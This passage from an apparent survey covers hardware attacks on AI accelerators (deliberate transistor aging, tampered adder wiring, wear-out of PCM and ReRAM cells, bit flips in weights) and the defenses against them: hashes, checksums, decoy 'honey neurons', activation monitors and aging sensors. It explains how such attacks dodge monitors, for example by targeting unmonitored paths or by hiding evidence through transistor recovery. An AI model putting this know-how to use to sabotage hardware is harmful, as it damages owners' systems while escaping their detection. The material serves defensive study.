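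The rate of aging is weaker evidence of an attack than the figure of 7.1 suggests, because ordinary programs age the path at very different rates. One benchmark, which often left the floating-point unit idle, aged it at 0.2 times the average rate, while another, which used the unit constantly, aged it at 3.4 times the average. The strongest attack was only about twice as fast as the second benchmark. By the sixth-root law, the slowdown it caused would be only about 13% larger than the slowdown from running that benchmark constantly for the same time. An investigator who doesn't know what the chip ran could easily confuse the two.

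The attack programs also used about as much power as ordinary ones, so a monitor that looks for unusual activity in the unit could overlook them. Heat would add to the damage, and the researchers are working on programs that combine both effects.

### Chips that age badly by design

An attacker in the supply chain can make a chip wear out early without running a program on it. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) simulates this attack on digital AI accelerators, which contain many multipliers built from adders. A dishonest factory or design supplier changes some of the wiring inside the adders. Every sum is still correct, so the chip passes its tests after manufacture, but the change concentrates stress on certain transistors, which age faster than the rest. The change adds no components and takes up practically no extra space.

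Heidary and Joardar compared tampered multipliers with untampered ones of the same age, using a model of a 22-nanometer process that included NBTI but no other form of aging. They report these increases in the delay of the slowest path, for tampering with all the adders in that path:

| Type of 8-bit multiplier | Extra delay after 1 year | Extra delay after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Array | 16% | 29% |
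| Wallace tree | 29% | 48% |

Further simulations randomly varied the transistors' starting thresholds and the inputs, as would happen in real chips. With this variation, the extra delay after one year was 13% and 26%, so ordinary manufacturing differences don't cancel out the attack.

To find the effect on neural networks, Heidary and Joardar set the guardband at the longest delay an untampered multiplier reaches in four years. The untampered baseline therefore makes no timing errors in that period, and any errors in the other chips come from the tampering. When every adder in an 8-bit array multiplier was altered, 16% of all possible input pairs were likely to produce an error after four years. By then, the networks had lost 38% accuracy on average across the models and data sets, and up to 64%. The image classifier Darknet lost 55%, while a language model lost 15% on a simple task with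 two possible answers.

These losses depend on the guardband. Karimi and colleagues note that manufacturers also use guardbands to cover dips in supply voltage. A real chip may therefore have more spare time than the simulated one, which would delay its errors. In *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, an earlier paper on the attack, Heidary and Joardar report a 72% longer execution time after four years and an average accuracy loss of 66%. They measured that slowdown from the chip's initial speed, so it includes aging that would have happened anyway. The comparison with an untampered chip of the same age is a better measure of the attacker's effect.

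Accuracy stayed nearly constant in the early years of the simulation and began to fall only when the guardband ran out. An owner who tests only the network's accuracy would get no warning, even though an array multiplier is already 16% slower than it should be after one year. Measuring the delay would reveal the problem sooner if the owner knew how fast an unaltered chip should age. A second chip from the same batch would be a poor standard because it probably has the same altered wiring.

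The best evidence of this attack is in the wiring. An investigator with the original design could check whether the factory built what the designer specified. If the wiring differs in exactly the adders that affect the slowest paths, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the wiring matches a design that the suspected supplier provided, the comparison proves little. Both versions of the wiring add correctly, so an honest designer who never considered aging could have chosen the harmful one.

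Analog chips do most of their multiplication in the crossbar, which has no adders for this attack to alter. But a chip that splits each weight among several cells has to combine the results, usually with digital adders, and those could be vulnerable.

Manufacturers could also control aging after the sale. In *An Enhanced Planned Obsolescence Attack by Aging Networks-on-Chip*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied chips with many processor cores, which exchange data through a network of small routers. The busiest router usually wears out first and can make the whole chip fail. In their scheme, the manufacturer spreads traffic evenly during the warranty and afterwards sends more of it through the busiest router. Spreading traffic evenly lengthened that router's expected lifetime by about 18%, and sending more through it shortened its expected lifetime by about 48%.

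Zhao and colleagues point out that many other attacks on such networks leave traces like lost data or wrong results, while this one has no visible effect until the router fails. Failures also occur at random times over several years, so they look like ordinary bad luck, whereas customers would notice if every device broke the day after its warranty ended.

Routers near the center of a chip or next to the memory carry more traffic anyway, so a worn router there isn't suspicious in itself. Even without an attack, the longest-lived router lasted 2 to 2.5 times as long as the shortest-lived one, depending on the routing method, so an attack that halved one router's life could look like natural variation. The history of the wear would be more revealing, because if many devices began to age faster on the same date after purchase, their workloads would be an unlikely cause.

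### Using up a memory cell's writes

An attacker can wear out PCM or ReRAM cells by writing to them very often. *WoLFRaM* (Yavits, Orosa and colleagues, 2020) puts PCM's endurance at 1 million to 100 million writes per cell. Tisha and Guin give 10 million to 1 billion and describe PCM as prone to wear-out attacks.

According to *SoftWear* (2020), a program that took ten years to wear out a DRAM cell would wear out a PCM cell within five minutes. The program writes to the same cell about 3.3 million times a second, or a billion times in five minutes. At that rate, a PCM cell with the endurance that Yavits and colleagues give would last between 0.3 and 30 seconds. These calculations assume that every write reaches the same cell, which a well-designed memory would not allow.

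The usual protection is wear-leveling, in which the memory controller keeps moving data to different physical locations so that no cell receives too many of the writes. If each cell endures 100 million writes and the controller spreads the attack evenly over a million locations, wearing out a cell takes almost a year instead of 30 seconds.

Simple forms of wear-leveling move data after a fixed number of writes. Yavits and colleagues warn that an attacker who works out this number can keep most of the writes on one location anyway. Their design, WoLFRaM, moves data at random moments to random places, which they say makes such an attack impractical. In their evaluation, WoLFRaM slowed the memory by 0.51% on average for ordinary programs. *Architecting Optically-Controlled Phase Change Memory* (2021) lists random placement and forms of encryption that need few extra writes among the common defenses.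 Tisha and Guin caution that attackers might exploit wear-leveling itself.

An attack on a memory without wear-leveling leaves a small group of dead cells among others that are almost new. Wear-leveling also removes this clue, because it spreads the attack's wear evenly across the whole memory, as many years of normal service would. The investigator then has to rely on the number of writes and the time they took. A memory that has used up half its endurance in a month must have had an extraordinary workload, but a high count doesn't show whether the cause was an attacker or a badly written program.

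Ordinary wear-leveling is poorly suited to a crossbar. In normal memory, the controller can move data anywhere as long as it records the new address. In a crossbar, a weight's position ties it to one input and one output, so the chip can't move individual weights. It could, however, swap whole rows or columns and reorder the inputs or outputs to match.

A chip that only runs a trained network writes so rarely that it may not need wear-leveling, unless an attacker can trigger writes. One possible way is to make the chip recalibrate by reprogramming its cells. If the cells endure a million pulses and each reprogramming takes ten pulses per cell, the chip can reprogram itself 100,000 times. The cells would last more than 11 years if the chip did this once an hour, but only 69 days if it did so once a minute. An attacker without permission to write might provoke such frequent reprogramming by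 continually disturbing the chip, for example with heat. The repair system's log would show only authorized writes, even though those writes were wearing out the cells.

The way a chip writes to ReRAM can also reduce the memory's endurance. Tisha and Guin describe how unwanted capacitance in a cell's circuit lets the current overshoot during a write. The filament then grows too thick, and later writes need more current and time. They cite research suggesting that an attacker who increased this capacitance could make the cells unreliable and possibly wear them out. The write count would then look normal even though each write did more damage than it should. None of these works reports deliberately wearing out a physical analog crossbar, so the evidence for endurance attacks on such chips is still indirect.

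### Unmonitored paths and partial recovery

Some chips contain monitors that measure how close a path is to missing the end of its clock cycle. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* points out that these monitors cover only selected paths, usually the slowest ones, because each monitor uses space and power. Karimi and colleagues also consider it infeasible to monitor every path. An attacker who knows the design can target an unmonitored path that is nearly as slow as the monitored ones.

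An attacker may lose little by choosing such a path. In the simulated OpenSPARC processor, the ten slowest paths differed in delay by only about 2%. The slowest exceeded the 10% guardband after less than a month of attack, and the tenth-slowest did so after two months. A monitor on a nearby path could still register part of the damage, because paths often share gates. In the RISC-V simulation, some paths near the target also slowed down, by varying amounts.

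Karimi and colleagues therefore propose defenses that don't depend on finding the damaged path. One moves running programs from core to core at regular intervals to interrupt the stress. In their simulation, this slowed the processor by an average of 0.14%. Another runs "healing" instructions that let the stressed transistors recover, which slowed it by 0.18%. Healing instructions designed for one path may not help another, so the team suggests using both methods. The 2025 researchers also consider counters that look for suspicious instruction patterns, but expect a skilled programmer to find ways around them.

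The second obstacle is that transistors partly recover once the stress stops. The 2025 researchers note that an attacker might use this to make the fault appear only for a limited time and then "cover the tracks". They did not simulate such a recovery, so it is unclear how much of the evidence would disappear. The permanent damage would remain, but it might be too small to cause errors.

An owner could lose the same evidence by accident. If the owner switches off a chip that has started making errors and sends it to a laboratory, it may work again by the time it arrives. Measuring the chip immediately, at the temperature and voltage at which the errors occurred, would be more useful. A chip that automatically runs healing instructions after an alarm also repairs some of the damage before anyone has measured it.

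## Testing the network's behavior and weights

An owner can look for damage by running the network and examining its outputs, or by reading the stored weights and comparing them with a reference copy. Researchers have built several checks of each kind, most for digital processors. The checks differ in the resources they need and in the damage they miss.

### Accuracy on labeled samples

The simplest health check runs the network on inputs whose correct answers (labels) are known and counts the mistakes. It raises an alarm if accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The difficulty is chance, because a healthy network that is right 95% of the time will score a little more or less than 95% on any particular sample. *Silent Blindness*, the study of faults in malware detectors, gives a formula for the number of labeled inputs an owner needs:

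n ≈ 7.8 p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the normal accuracy and e is the fall the owner wants to detect. The factor 7.8 allows for a false alarm in 5% of tests, counting suspiciously high scores as well as low ones, and for a missed fall in 20%. For a network with 95% accuracy, the formula gives:

| Fall in accuracy | Labeled inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 150 |
| 1 point | About 3,700 |
| 0.1 points | About 370,000 |

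Detecting a fall one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many inputs. People usually have to label the inputs, and a device in the field rarely has labels for those it receives. An owner who tested a healthy chip every day with new inputs would also get about 18 false alarms a year.

Reusing the same inputs removes most of this chance variation. A healthy digital network should give the same answers every time, so a single changed answer is a reason to investigate. On an analog chip, read noise can change an answer whenever two outputs are close, as they were for the second input in the cat-and-dog example, so the owner first has to find out how many answers normally change between runs.

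Accuracy can also stay the same when the hardware is faulty. *Silent Blindness* simulated faults in malware detectors and measured the share of malware caught and the share of harmless programs flagged. In tree-based detectors, which classify a program by a series of comparisons, an average of 72.3% of the faults changed both shares by less than 0.1 percentage points (70.2% counting only the configurations with complete results). In detectors that calculate weighted sums, as neural networks do, only 30.9% of faults had so little effect.

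These were digital malware detectors, and some of the weighted-sum designs had as few as 25 places for a fault, so the percentages can't be applied to an analog network with hundreds of thousands of cells. But the study's warning that a steady rate can hide changes in individual answers does apply. If a fault makes a detector miss one malicious program it used to catch and catch another it used to miss, its score stays the same. Comparing its answers one by one with the earlier ones would reveal both changes.

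A few parts of a hardware malware detector can account for most of the danger from faults. In one tree-based detector, the worst single fault cut the share of malware caught from 97.0% to 36.9%. Protecting 16 of its 115 parts would limit the worst loss to 3.3 percentage points, assuming the protection works perfectly. One form of protection detects errors by duplicating a part and comparing the two results, which takes about half as much extra circuitry as correcting them. Detecting the fault without correcting it may be enough for a malware detector, because the computer can switch to scanning programs in software when a fault is found.

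### Special test inputs

A small change in the weights has little effect on the network's output for many ordinary test inputs, which represent its normal work. Designers can calculate test inputs for which the output changes more. Earlier methods for crossbars needed from 16 to about 10,000 test inputs, and some also changed the network or required its training data.

Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduced the number to one. They start with random noise or a stock photograph and adjust its pixels until the undamaged network's outputs, one for each class, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted photograph looks the same as the original to the naked eye. The chip stores it and runs it through the network at regular intervals. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the outputs, it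 then calculates

D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D is 0 if the outputs have the expected mean and spread, and the alarm goes off when D reaches a threshold t. For example, if the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises by 1%, D is about 0.0001.

Ahmed and Tahoori simulated eight networks, with 1,000 damaged copies for each type and strength of damage. The test detected every damaged copy in most settings but missed some at the lowest fault rates. In one series of tests, lowering the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 raised the worst detection rate from 99.1% to 100%. By the formula, the lower threshold corresponds to only a 0.03% change in the spread of the outputs.

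Such a sensitive test could be useless on a real analog chip. The simulated damage included random variation of about 1% in the weights, which triggered the alarm for every copy of the six image classifiers. In the models described in the section on aging, read noise is about as large, at 1–2% of a cell's conductance, so a healthy chip might trigger the alarm on its first day. The detection rates cover only damaged copies, so they don't measure how often false alarms would occur. An owner would have to run the test many times on a healthy chip and set the threshold above the normal range, but the test would then miss smaller faults.

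Another limitation is that the method uses only the mean and spread of the outputs, so D would not change if damage swapped the outputs for "cat" and "dog". Comparing each output with its own saved expected value would detect the swap. The test also misses faults in any crossbar row that receives no voltage, because that row contributes nothing to the result. A second test input that drives different rows would help.

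The 2023 method works best for networks with at least 20 output classes, since a mean and spread calculated from two or five outputs are unreliable. In *Few-Shot Testing*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2024) removed this limit by storing a range of values for each pixel, so that the chip can generate several slightly different images from one stored pattern and combine the results. They designed the pattern so that a healthy network's outputs are nearly equal, and a large spread triggers the alarm. A network with 100 or more outputs needs only one image, while a network with a single output needs several.

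### Hashes and checksums

Reading the weights avoids the problem of choosing inputs. Before deploying a digital network, the owner can calculate a hash, a short number that a fixed formula derives from all the weights. A good formula almost never gives two different sets of weights the same hash. The device recalculates the hash later, and any mismatch triggers an alarm. This check needs no labels, and it detects a flipped bit that affects one input in a million as easily as one that ruins the network.

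*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses this method while the network is running. To keep the check fast enough for small devices, it hashes only the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by changing a different layer. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a bit-flip attack on the same classifier three times with different sample inputs, and no single layer was hit in every run. Hashing every layer would remove this risk but take longer.

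A checksum is simpler than a hash. Suppose a group of four weights has the codes 37, 12, −5 and 20, which add up to 64. If the top bit of the first weight flips, 37 becomes −91 and the sum falls to −64, so the check detects the error. If the top bit of −5 flips too, it becomes 123 and the sum is 64 again, so the check misses both errors, although a hash would almost certainly change.

Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, describe a method called RADAR that uses an even shorter checksum, just two bits for each group of weights. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlikely Hero*, also use a two-bit checksum, to protect analog chips that compute with light. Their checksum focuses on the top bits, which attackers usually choose. They caution that it can miss altered weights and can't show which weight in a group has changed. When a group fails the check, their method sets all its weights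 to a shared value chosen in advance. An image classifier repaired this way, with some of its most sensitive weights also stored in a more robust code, reached 83–86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using about 2% more memory.

A check of the weights doesn't detect changes to the program that uses them. Yan and colleagues cite an attack in which one flipped bit in a shared mathematics library corrupts the calculations of every network that uses the library. *BitShield* found that defenses designed for stored models don't protect networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, and proposes a defense for those networks.

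Yan and colleagues protect both weights and code by inserting random dummy operations, which shift everything in memory. An attacker who aims at a particular bit then hits an arbitrary one, and changing an arbitrary bit is usually harmless. They tested this assumption on a library with 154,554 conditional jumps, the points where a program can take one of two paths. Reversing a jump lowered a classifier's accuracy in only 85 cases and caused a crash or a timeout in another 148.

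### What tolerance costs on an analog chip

An exact hash fails on analog weights because two readings of the same cell differ. Suppose the chip converts each conductance to a whole number and every cell has a 99.9% chance of giving the same number twice. All 8,064 cells of the largest array used by Renaudineau and colleagues would match in only about 3 of 10,000 checks. With a 99% chance per cell, they would practically never all match. In both cases, the hash would almost always change even if nobody had tampered with the chip.

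Rounding the readings more coarsely makes the hash stable but hides real changes. One possible design splits each weight among cells with four levels, 28 µS apart. If the chip rounds each reading to the nearest level, noise rarely affects the result. But a cell's conductance could shift by 13 µS without changing the hash, and in the most significant cell this would alter the weight by about 30 on a scale of 0 to 255.

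Owners can instead save a reading of every cell and allow later readings to differ from it by up to a fixed tolerance. The table below assumes an array of 8,064 cells whose readings ordinarily vary around the saved values in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 µS. The last column shows the effect on a weight stored as the difference between a 60 µS cell and a 50 µS cell if both shift toward each other by the full tolerance.

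| Tolerance | False alarms per check | Part of the weight that can disappear unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 µS | About 370 | 40% |
| 3 µS | About 22 | 60% |
| 4 µS | About 0.5 | 80% |
| 5 µS | About 0.005 | All of it |

At the rate of drift that Renaudineau and colleagues measured in real cells, a tolerance of 3 µS would cause about 750 false alarms after 90 days instead of 22. The owner therefore has to either increase the tolerance with the time since programming or predict each cell's drift and compare the reading with the prediction.

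Measuring many cells together can reveal changes that are too small to flag in individual cells. If all 100 cells in a column shift by 3 µS in the same direction, each stays within a tolerance slightly above 3 µS, but the column's total conductance changes by 300 µS. Independent natural shifts of about 1 µS per cell partly cancel, changing the total by only about 10 µS. PCM drift, temperature and other shared changes also affect the total, so the owner has to correct for them first. If half the cells rise and half fall, the total may stay the same, but measuring different random selections of rows would still expose the change.

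Much of an analog chip is digital, and exact hashes still work on that part. The owner can hash the file of target weights, the biases, the drift corrections and the control program. The hash would detect a bit flipped in the weight file before the chip is programmed, and it would also cover the high-precision numbers that CoarseHammer attacks. Every authorized recalibration that changes these numbers requires a new hash.

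### Planted sensitive neurons

NeuroPots, a method by Liu and colleagues, avoids checking all the weights by luring attackers to particular ones. It plants "honey neurons" in the network, named after honeypots, the decoy computers that security teams use to attract intruders. The method relies on most bit-flip attacks searching for the weights with the largest gradients.

A weight's gradient depends partly on the activation it multiplies, which is the value the previous neuron passes on. NeuroPots increases the activation of a few neurons and shrinks the weights that follow them by the same factor. For example, an activation of 3 times a weight of 0.4 gives 1.2. Doubling the activation to 6 and halving the weight to 0.2 also gives 1.2, so the network works as before. But a bit flip that adds 1.28 to the weight now changes the result by 7.68 instead of 3.84, so the attacker's search is likely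 to select this weight.

While the network runs, the device compares checksums of the honey weights with saved values. Any difference triggers an alarm, and the device restores the affected weights from a clean copy in protected memory. In ResNet-34, the honey weights are only about 0.5% of all weights, so both steps are quick.

Liu and colleagues tested six networks against three ordinary attacks and four that tried to avoid the decoys, and the alarm detected every attack. Repair was less reliable because some flips landed on other weights. On average, it restored accuracy to within three points of normal in 85–90% of the ordinary attacks and 75–82% of the others. The method added 1.1–9.7% to the running time and reduced accuracy by 0.1–1.9 points. Checking randomly chosen neurons instead, in the smallest network, detected over 90% of attacks only if the device checked at least half the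 neurons, which made the network 2.6 times slower.

An attacker who knows exactly which neurons are decoys can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues add more decoys in the sensitive layers and make other sensitive neurons less attractive. In ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips the attacker needed from 14 to as many as 243. Honey weights don't lure attacks that don't search for sensitive weights. CoarseHammer, for example, flips random bits in the biases, so an owner would need a separate check of the biases.

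Random faults also mostly miss the decoy weights because there are so few of them. An alarm from NeuroPots is therefore better evidence of a deliberate search than a failed accuracy test is, especially if several bit flips have landed on decoy weights and hardly any elsewhere.

The method would be harder to use in a crossbar. Halving a weight halves the difference between its two conductances, while the cells' noise and drift stay about the same size. The doubled activation then multiplies those errors, so the honey neurons would amplify the effects of natural aging as well as those of attacks. The checksum would also need a tolerance for noise and drift. Liu and colleagues tested only networks with 8-bit digital weights.

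### Statistics of internal activations

BARE-AI, which Rahaman and colleagues proposed in October 2026, monitors a network during its normal work without labels or access to the weights. Small counters on the chip summarize the activations in each layer. They record, for example, how many values are near zero, how evenly the values are spread, how often extreme values occur and how closely the pattern resembles a saved profile of the healthy network. A small classifier, trained on healthy and attacked networks, classifies the combination as normal or abnormal. The alarm threshold is the average for healthy runs plus two standard deviations.

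Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% on vision models and 74–95% on language models. The result depends on which bits flip:

| Test | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips in the exponent | 95–98% |
| Flips in the sign bit | 90–93% |
| Flips in the mantissa (low-order digits) | 70–75% |
| One random flip | 91.3% |
| Eight random flips | 97.4% |
| Attacks designed to keep the statistics normal | 93.8–94.3% |
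| 200 flips in the language model BERT-Large | 74% |

The last two rows need some explanation. In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew which statistics the monitor uses and chose bits and inputs together to disturb those statistics as little as possible. The monitor still missed only 5.1–5.8% of these attacks. In BERT-Large, the flips reduced the network's accuracy from 91% to 1.25%, yet the monitor's own accuracy was only 74%. A few labeled questions would have revealed that drop immediately, which is a good reason to keep an ordinary accuracy test alongside the monitor.

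The monitor slows the network by about 10% and adds less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to chip area. With only 20 counters, the slowdown falls to about 6% and detection accuracy is 93.6%. Unlike the overhead of error-correcting memory, the monitor's overhead does not depend on how many flips it has to detect. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy in software with a combination of three large classifiers, but the overhead estimates are for a much smaller neural network that would imitate them on the chip and may be less accurate.

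False alarms could also be a problem. In the tests with a few random flips, the false-alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. If a camera processed ten images a second and the monitor judged each one separately, a rate of 3% would mean about 18 false alarms a minute. The owner could respond only after several alarms in a short period, but an unusual scene might cause several false alarms in a row.

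BARE-AI looks for any deviation from the healthy profile, whatever the cause. Rahaman and colleagues state that the flips it is meant to detect may come from attacks or accidental hardware faults. Unfamiliar inputs can also change the activations, a problem the researchers leave to future work. For example, a roadside camera might produce unusual statistics on the first snowy day of winter even though its hardware is fine. Running a stored test image after each alarm would help, because the image is always the same, so any change in the activations must come from the hardware.

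On an analog chip, drift would slowly move the statistics away from the saved profile. Rahaman and colleagues tested only digital weights, so nobody knows how soon normal aging would set off the alarm. The owner could update the profile at each recalibration, but the new profile might also include the effects of an attack.

The monitor is fairly well protected from Rowhammer. Its few kilobytes of data stay in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect, and error correction for that data adds very little overhead. A Trojan added at the factory could still bypass the monitor, so the owner would also need to inspect the design and test the chip for Trojans.

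### How harmful changes can pass

A behavior test can miss a targeted change because it contains none of the inputs the change affects. If a fault changes the answer for one input in 10,000, there is a 69% chance that a random sample of 3,700 inputs includes no such input. Repeating the test every day with the same sample doesn't improve the chance of catching the fault. With a new sample each day, the owner would test 1.35 million inputs in a year, and the fault would affect about 135 of them. Using fresh inputs is better than repeating a fixed test, even though fixed inputs make small changes easier to see.

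Attackers can confine the damage to rare inputs. Liu and colleagues describe targeted bit flips that make a network mistake one class for another and hardly affect the rest. Suppose a network sorts inputs into 1,000 equally common classes and is right 95% of the time in each. If an attack makes it fail completely on one class, its overall accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. The owner would need about 410,000 labeled inputs to detect this fall, according to the formula from *Silent Blindness*.

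Checking each class separately is far more efficient. If its mistakes are independent, a healthy network would get all five test images in a class wrong only about three times in 10 million. Five images per class, or 5,000 in total, would therefore be enough to expose the attack. Owners who care most about particular classes, such as stop signs, can test those more often.

Testing by class doesn't help if the damage appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. Yan and colleagues describe an attack that flips bits in a network's last layer so that such a trigger produces the answer the attacker wants. A normal test set wouldn't contain the trigger. But the altered weights stay in memory, so a hash would reveal the change in a digital network even if the trigger never appeared. On an analog chip, comparing the cells directly would reveal the changes only if they exceeded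 the tolerance. Smaller tolerances for the most sensitive cells would limit the changes an attacker could hide there, but would also cause more frequent false alarms from those cells.

Ahmed and Tahoori recommend testing the network, retraining or recalibrating it if the result is bad, and testing it again. If it passes the second test, it returns to service; otherwise it needs a stronger correction or new hardware. After an attack, however, the network may pass the second test only because the correction has hidden the damage. Saving the failed test result and the cell readings before any correction would preserve the evidence.

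The danger is greater if the owner also replaces the reference copy after each recalibration. Suppose someone shifts a cell by 1 µS every month and the tolerance is 3 µS. A comparison with the previous month's reading would never trigger an alarm, and after a year the cell would be off by 12 µS. A comparison with the original reading would trigger one in the fourth month. Natural drift makes the original reading less accurate, but the owner can keep using it by adjusting for the expected drift. The owner has to store the original reading where the recalibration software can't overwrite it.

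## Sensors that record stress and age

Sensors on a chip can record events such as overheating as they happen, and some also measure how much the transistors have aged. Tests of a network's outputs and weights can reveal damage, but they don't record the conditions that caused it, and a chip that once overheated for an hour may still pass every test. Researchers developed nearly all of these sensors for digital logic, so they suit the converters and control circuits of an analog chip better than its memory cells.

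### How a ring oscillator measures wear

A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates, usually an odd number of inverters, whose output is the opposite of their input. The loop can never settle, so every point in it keeps switching between 0 and 1 at a frequency of

f = 1 / (2 N d)

where N is the number of gates and d the delay of each. With 51 gates and a delay of 4.9 picoseconds, the frequency is about 2 gigahertz. As the transistors age, d grows and the frequency falls, so the chip can measure wear by counting oscillations over a fixed time.

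Temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing differences also change the frequency. Designers therefore add a twin that stays off except during measurements and so hardly ages. In this example, use has slowed the first oscillator by 2%, and warming slows both by 3%:

| State of the chip | Oscillator in constant use | Rarely used twin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 25 °C | 2,000 MHz | 2,010 MHz | 0.995 |
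| New, warm | 1,940 MHz | 1,950 MHz | 0.995 |
| Worn, 25 °C | 1,960 MHz | 2,010 MHz | 0.975 |
| Worn, warm | 1,901 MHz | 1,950 MHz | 0.975 |

The new chip looks more worn when warm than the worn chip does at 25 °C if only the first oscillator is measured. Using the ratio avoids this mistake. The ratio starts slightly below 1 because no two oscillators are identical, so someone has to record its starting value before the chip goes into service.

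The difference between the two frequencies, called the beat frequency, makes very small changes visible. In the new chip it is 10 MHz. If the first oscillator slows by 0.1%, or 2 MHz, the beat frequency rises to 12 MHz, a change of 20%. *Silicon odometer* (2007) used this effect on a test chip to measure delays 50 times more finely than earlier methods. A later sensor, described in *An All BTI (N-PBTI, N-NBTI, P-PBTI, P-NBTI) Odometer*, resolved frequency changes as small as 0.01% and interrupted the stress for only 4 microseconds. A short interruption helps because transistors begin to recover as soon as the stress stops.

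*Differential Aging Sensor using Sub-threshold Leakage Current to Detect Recycled ICs*, by Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues, proposes measuring leakage instead of frequency. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and this leakage shrinks exponentially as aging raises the threshold voltage. In simulation, the oscillator's frequency fell by 5.0% after 15 days of use and 23.7% after three years. The time its output took to discharge through the leakage rose by 14.7% and 60.5% over the same periods, which makes short use easier to detect.

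Estimating age from wear is much less precise than measuring the wear. Transistor slowdown grows with the sixth root of time, so a slowdown reading that is 5% too high (2.1% instead of 2.0%, say) gives an age that is 34% too high. The same slowdown could also come from a shorter time at a higher voltage or temperature.

An oscillator also measures only its own wear. Sengupta and Sapatnekar therefore use oscillators scattered through a circuit to predict how much the circuits around them have slowed, but a program that stresses one selected path could age that path far more than it ages the nearest oscillator. Oscillators can still record local heating. In *Reliability Under Stress*, Douadi heated selected regions of several FPGAs for 11 weeks and found clearly distinguishable aging in the oscillators there. An owner who wants to know which part of a chip someone heated therefore needs oscillators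 in several places.

### Sensors that raise an alarm

Wear builds up over months, while a voltage dip may last only a few clock cycles. Designers detect such brief events with digital delay sensors. At the start of a clock cycle, a signal enters a long chain of gates that pass it on unchanged. When the cycle ends, storage elements along the chain record how far the signal has traveled. Heat or a low voltage slows the signal down, and cold or a high voltage speeds it up.

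In 2020, Anik, Guilley and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Aging on Digital Sensors*, simulated such a sensor with 33 storage elements. At 25 °C and 1.2 V, the signal reached position 18. The sensor raised an alarm if the average position fell below 13 or rose above 23. These were the average positions when the sensor was new:

| Condition | Position |
|---|---|
| 1.2 V, 0 °C | About 24 |
| 1.2 V, 25 °C | 18 |
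| 1.2 V, 40 °C | About 14.5 |
| 1.0 V, 25 °C | About 13.5 |

In the PHANTOM simulations, an attacker using one part of a shared chip heated another tenant's part by 15 to more than 50 K. Warming of 15 K would lower this sensor's reading from 18 to about 14.5, which is noticeable but still within its limits. Stronger heating would probably set off the alarm.

Averaging over several clock cycles removes noise but can hide a very short attack. A later version of the sensor therefore averages over at most eight cycles in tests and also reports an error when the position jumps sharply from one cycle to the next.

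A delay sensor doesn't show whether heat or low voltage slowed the signal. This can be an advantage for an alarm, because high voltage can compensate for high temperature, so a circuit may still work at a temperature that would set off a separate temperature alarm. To find the cause, an investigator would still need separate temperature and voltage readings.

### When the alarm sensor ages

The sensor's own transistors also slow as they age. In the 2020 simulation, the position at 24 °C and 1.2 V fell from 18.5 when the sensor was new to 16 after two years and 15 after seven. A seven-year-old sensor at 24 °C therefore gives almost the same reading as a new one at 40 °C.

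As a result, an old sensor can raise a false alarm in mild warmth, because its own slowness adds to the slowing caused by heat. It can also miss an abnormally high voltage, because aging offsets the speedup that the voltage causes. High voltage makes transistors age faster, so an old sensor may miss a condition that an attacker would use to wear out the chip.

After five years, the sensor missed 3–12% of the alarms it would have raised when new, and the false-alarm rate was 15–25%. Both rates varied with the choice of limits. With limits of 10 and 26 instead of 13 and 23, the sensor missed about a quarter as many alarms and raised about half as many false ones. Wider limits also make even a new sensor miss more attacks. These figures don't count those misses because they only compare the old sensor with the same sensor when new.

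Anik, Danger and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Failures and Attacks via Digital Sensors*, report a total error of only 0.83% for a new sensor and at most about 1.6% over seven years. Both studies simulated similar sensors in the same 45-nanometer technology, but they measured different things:

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | What the same sensor would have reported when new | Whether the circuit beside the sensor really failed |
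| Main reason for an alarm | Signal too slow or too fast | Signal too slow |
| Range tested | 0 to 40 °C, 1.0 to 1.4 V | −10 to 150 °C, 0.4 to 1.4 V |
| Result | After five years, 3–12% missed alarms and 15–25% false alarms | 28 errors in 3,381 conditions when new, 25 of them missed alarms |

The first difference is probably the most important. In the 2021 study, the sensor protected part of an encryption circuit, and both aged together. At 1.2 V, the circuit worked up to 105 °C when new but only up to 86 °C after seven years. An alarm at 95 °C would therefore be false when the circuit was new but correct after seven years. In the 2020 study, any such extra alarm would have counted as false.

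The wider range also lowers the error rate, because it includes many conditions in which the circuit obviously works or fails. All 28 errors occurred close to the boundary between working and failing. Raising the alarm limit by one position removed every missed alarm in the new sensor but caused more false alarms.

For the digital logic in an analog chip, the 2021 result is the more relevant one, because that logic should slow down at roughly the same rate as the sensor. There is no reason to expect the memory cells to age at that rate, so an old sensor's alarms would be less reliable for them.

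### Correcting a sensor with a rarely used twin

Two years after the first study, *Reducing Aging Impacts in Digital Sensors via Run-Time Calibration* (Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a correction that works like the pair of ring oscillators. The chip contains two identical delay sensors, one always on and one that runs for only eight clock cycles a month. Once a month, the chip reads both and stores the difference. If the main sensor reads 19 and its twin reads 22, the chip adds 3 to every reading of the main sensor for the next month. A later reading of 15 then becomes 18, which is within this version's limits of 17 and 27. Without the correction, the chip would raise a false alarm.

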